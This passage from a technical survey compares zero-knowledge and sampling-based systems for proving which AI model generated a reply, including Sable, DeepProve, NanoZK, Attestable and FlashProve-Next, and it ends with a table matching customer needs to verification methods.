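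Sable is the closest published alternative to FlashProve, though Solberg built it for open models. One proof covers every token of a reply, as well as the random sampling and the point where the reply stops. For Qwen2.5-32B, which has 32.5 billion weights, a proof over 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds on one NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 GPU. Sable can also prove a window of 16,384 tokens, 16 times as long as FlashProve's, in 398 seconds.

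The proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 MiB (141 MB), and verifying it takes about 19 seconds on one processor core. The proof is not zero-knowledge, so it can't be used for closed models. A batched proof also reveals some information about each conversation to everyone who checks it, so a provider should combine different customers' requests in one Sable proof only if a single auditor may read them all.

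Solberg gives an overhead of 41 to 50 times, which looks better than FlashProve's 70 to 95. But the two figures compare proving with different things. Solberg's baseline is the time Sable's own integer software needs to read the prompt and write 16 tokens. Anthropic's baseline is only vLLM's prefill, in floating point. The overhead of the same 92.5-second proof depends heavily on this choice:

| What the proof is compared with | Time | Overhead |
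|---|---|---|
| Sable's integer software, reading and writing | 1.86 seconds | 50 times |
| Sable's integer software, reading only | 1.30 seconds | 71 times |
| SGLang, an 8-bit floating-point program, reading and writing | About 1.06 seconds | About 90 times |
| SGLang, reading only | 0.46 seconds | About 200 times |

The last row is closest to Anthropic's method. With four sequences in one proof, Sable's figure drops to about 140. Even this isn't a direct comparison, because the models and GPUs differ.

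Proving time per weight and token is a better way to compare speed. FlashProve takes 0.56 trillionths of a second, counting only the weights each token uses, and Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 on Qwen2.5-32B. They are about equally fast on that model, although FlashProve also hides the weights. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture of experts, Sable takes 6 to 11 times as long as FlashProve by this measure, partly because committing to all the weights takes the same time however few of them a token uses.

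Solberg also measured how efficiently an integer model can be served, which matters to a FlashProve provider too. For a single request, Sable's software generates 27.5 tokens per second, compared with 25.3 for SGLang's 8-bit version of the same model. With 32 requests at once, it generates tokens at 79% of SGLang's speed, but it processes prompts 2.7 times more slowly. Over whole requests, with prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 512, a provider would need about 1.7 times as much GPU time. Some of that gap exists because Sable's software is less tuned, and it might shrink.

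Solberg plans to shrink the proofs and hide the weights by proving, in zero knowledge, that Sable's verifier accepted the original proof. The hashing in that second proof would add only about 6% to the proving time for 4,096 tokens, but the other parts don't exist yet.

### DeepProve and NanoZK: smaller models

*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes zero-knowledge proofs that cover all the tokens a model generates. The work comes mainly from Lagrange Labs, a company that builds proof systems. As in FlashProve's whole-reply check, the prover works from the finished reply. According to the project's documentation, the proof covers the computation up to the selection of the highest-scoring next token. This is stricter than FlashProve's criterion, but an honest reply generated with random sampling would fail.

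DeepProve can prove about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has 124 million weights, and 86 for Gemma 3, a newer family of open models from Google. Verification takes 1 to 3.7 seconds. Spreading the work over several machines raises the speed to as much as 1,855 tokens per minute and reduces the memory each machine needs. The documentation also lists Llama 2 as working. A customer who wants proofs for a small model may prefer DeepProve to adapting FlashProve, but DeepProve's published results don't show that it could prove outputs from a model of Maverick's size.

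*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) is at an earlier stage. It splits the model into layers and proves each one separately. Hashes connect the output of one layer to the input of the next, so a provider can't prove one layer on one text and the next layer on another. Different machines can prove different layers, and the proofs for a 12-layer model total only about 83 KB.

Wang ran the tests on one Intel processor without a GPU. The largest complete layer had a width of 128, meaning 128 numbers represent each token, and took 94 seconds to prove. At a width of 256, the test ran out of memory on the 64 GB machine. The smallest GPT-2 has a width of 768. Wang projects, but did not measure, that each layer of that size would take 68 seconds on a GPU, or about 14 minutes for all 12 layers one after another.

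NanoZK can hide the prompt as well as the weights from an auditor, which FlashProve cannot do, though the provider still sees the prompt. Wang also suggests that an auditor with little time could check only the layers where errors would affect the output most, but a full guarantee still requires checking every layer. Unlike FlashProve and Sable, NanoZK relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

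### Attestable: fast results without a public test

Attestable, a start-up, announced $20 million in funding on 11 August 2026. In its launch post, the company said that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been "considered impossible" and that it had solved the problem. noze compared this claim with the company's technical post, which is more cautious and in which the company calls its measurements "alpha results".

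The technical post reports proving Gemma 4 31B on one H100 at 53 tokens per second for one sequence of 16,000 tokens and 77 for a batch of four sequences of 4,000. Proofs are 4.35 to 7.92 MiB, and a processor checks them in 157 to 648 milliseconds. At the reported speeds, if each token uses all 31 billion weights, proving takes roughly 0.4 to 0.6 trillionths of a second per weight and token. That is close to the figures for both FlashProve and Sable, so the speeds are believable. The proofs are less than half the size of FlashProve's, and verification is at least 25 times faster.

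The system currently accepts up to 16,000 tokens. It proves the non-linear steps in floating point but converts the matrix products to 8-bit integers, so Song's objection to integer substitutes partly applies.

Security is much harder to judge. The post does not name the proof system or give the settings that determine how hard it would be to forge a proof. By 12 August, the company had not released anything that would let outsiders repeat the tests. A buyer should ask for the verifier's code and a full security analysis, because a fast check is of little use if the verifier might accept false proofs.

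### FlashProve-Next: checking samples of the floating-point model

Song, an independent researcher, wrote FlashProve-Next alone and published it in November 2026. Despite its name, it is not Anthropic's next version of FlashProve. The paper criticizes FlashProve for the overhead of proving every layer and for using an integer substitute for the served model, and it proposes a different system.

Song proposes to leave the serving software unchanged and check random parts of its work:

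1. The provider commits to its weights, number formats, hidden prompts and sampling rule, and to a limit on the rounding error in each kind of operation.
2. While the model answers, a small addition to the software saves the inputs and outputs of each block of computation.
3. After the reply, the provider commits to this record.
4. A hash of that commitment selects blocks and tokens at random. Expensive blocks are more likely to come up.
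5. The proof recomputes each selected block from its recorded inputs and shows that the recorded output is within the rounding limit.

Suppose a block should double its input, with an allowed error of 0.02. The recorded input is 4.02 and the recorded output is 8.05. The exact output is 8.04, so the error is 0.01 and the block passes. The next block starts from the recorded 8.05, so small errors don't build up from layer to layer.

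Random checks can miss errors, and with the default settings the guarantee applies only when at least half the computation is wrong. Song considers this reasonable because a provider that sends the whole request to a cheaper model gets nearly every block wrong. A customer can ask for a stricter threshold, but lowering it from 50% to 10% raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much computation.

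The system rejected no honest work in tests on five models, covering 1.85 million blocks of matrix products and 1.96 million rows of other operations. These results are encouraging but don't confirm Song's target of at most about one failed proof in a million honest replies. Even with no failures in 3.8 million checks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1 in 1.3 million per check. Each proof has 315 checks, so as many as 1 in 4,000 honest proofs could fail. Song therefore also relies on calculated rounding limits, which hold only if the GPU software keeps to them.

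FlashProve proves a single request to Maverick in 59 seconds. Song's proving results are for much smaller models. For Qwen3-0.6B, which has 0.6 billion weights, an 8 MiB proof took 450 seconds on one GPU. That proof used 153 samples and a weaker security setting, in which the random choice comes from an outside source after the provider has committed to its record. Song's test on a model with 30 billion weights took 1.5 seconds to prove, but it covered only one part of the system and used public weights.

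Song has not yet shown that sampling is cheaper in practice. The objection about integer substitutes is stronger, but a provider can avoid it by serving the integer model, if customers will pay for the extra GPU time Solberg measured and accept some loss of quality.

### Matching needs to methods

A provider can also combine methods. It could use trusted hardware for every request, sign each reply, and make FlashProve proofs for a random sample of those that fit in 1,024 tokens. Customers would then have quick evidence for ordinary use, and the sampled proofs would not depend on trusting the chip maker.

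| What somebody needs | Method to try first | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A record of the provider's claim for a later dispute | Signed receipt | The claim may be false |
| Evidence before a live chat or long agent session starts | Trusted hardware | The customer has to trust the chip maker, and the provider has physical access |
| A cheap check of an open model | Re-execution, with activation fingerprints if the provider supplies them | The checker needs the weights, the prompt and a large machine |
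| A laboratory's check of its own servers | Re-execution on a separate machine | The record of replies must be out of an attacker's reach |
| Proof of a whole long reply from an open model, including sampling | Sable | The proof is large, and the provider has to serve the integer model |
| Proof of a short output from a closed mixture of experts | FlashProve | The provider has to adapt and maintain the prototype |
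| Proof of every token from a small model with greedy decoding | DeepProve | Published results cover only a few model families |
| Proof that hides the prompt from the auditor | NanoZK, for research | Wang has measured complete layers only at small widths |
| Proof of a closed model in unchanged floating-point software | FlashProve-Next, for research | It allows some wrong computation, and full tests cover only small models |
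| A sign that AI wrote a text, whichever model it was | Watermark | Rewording can remove it |
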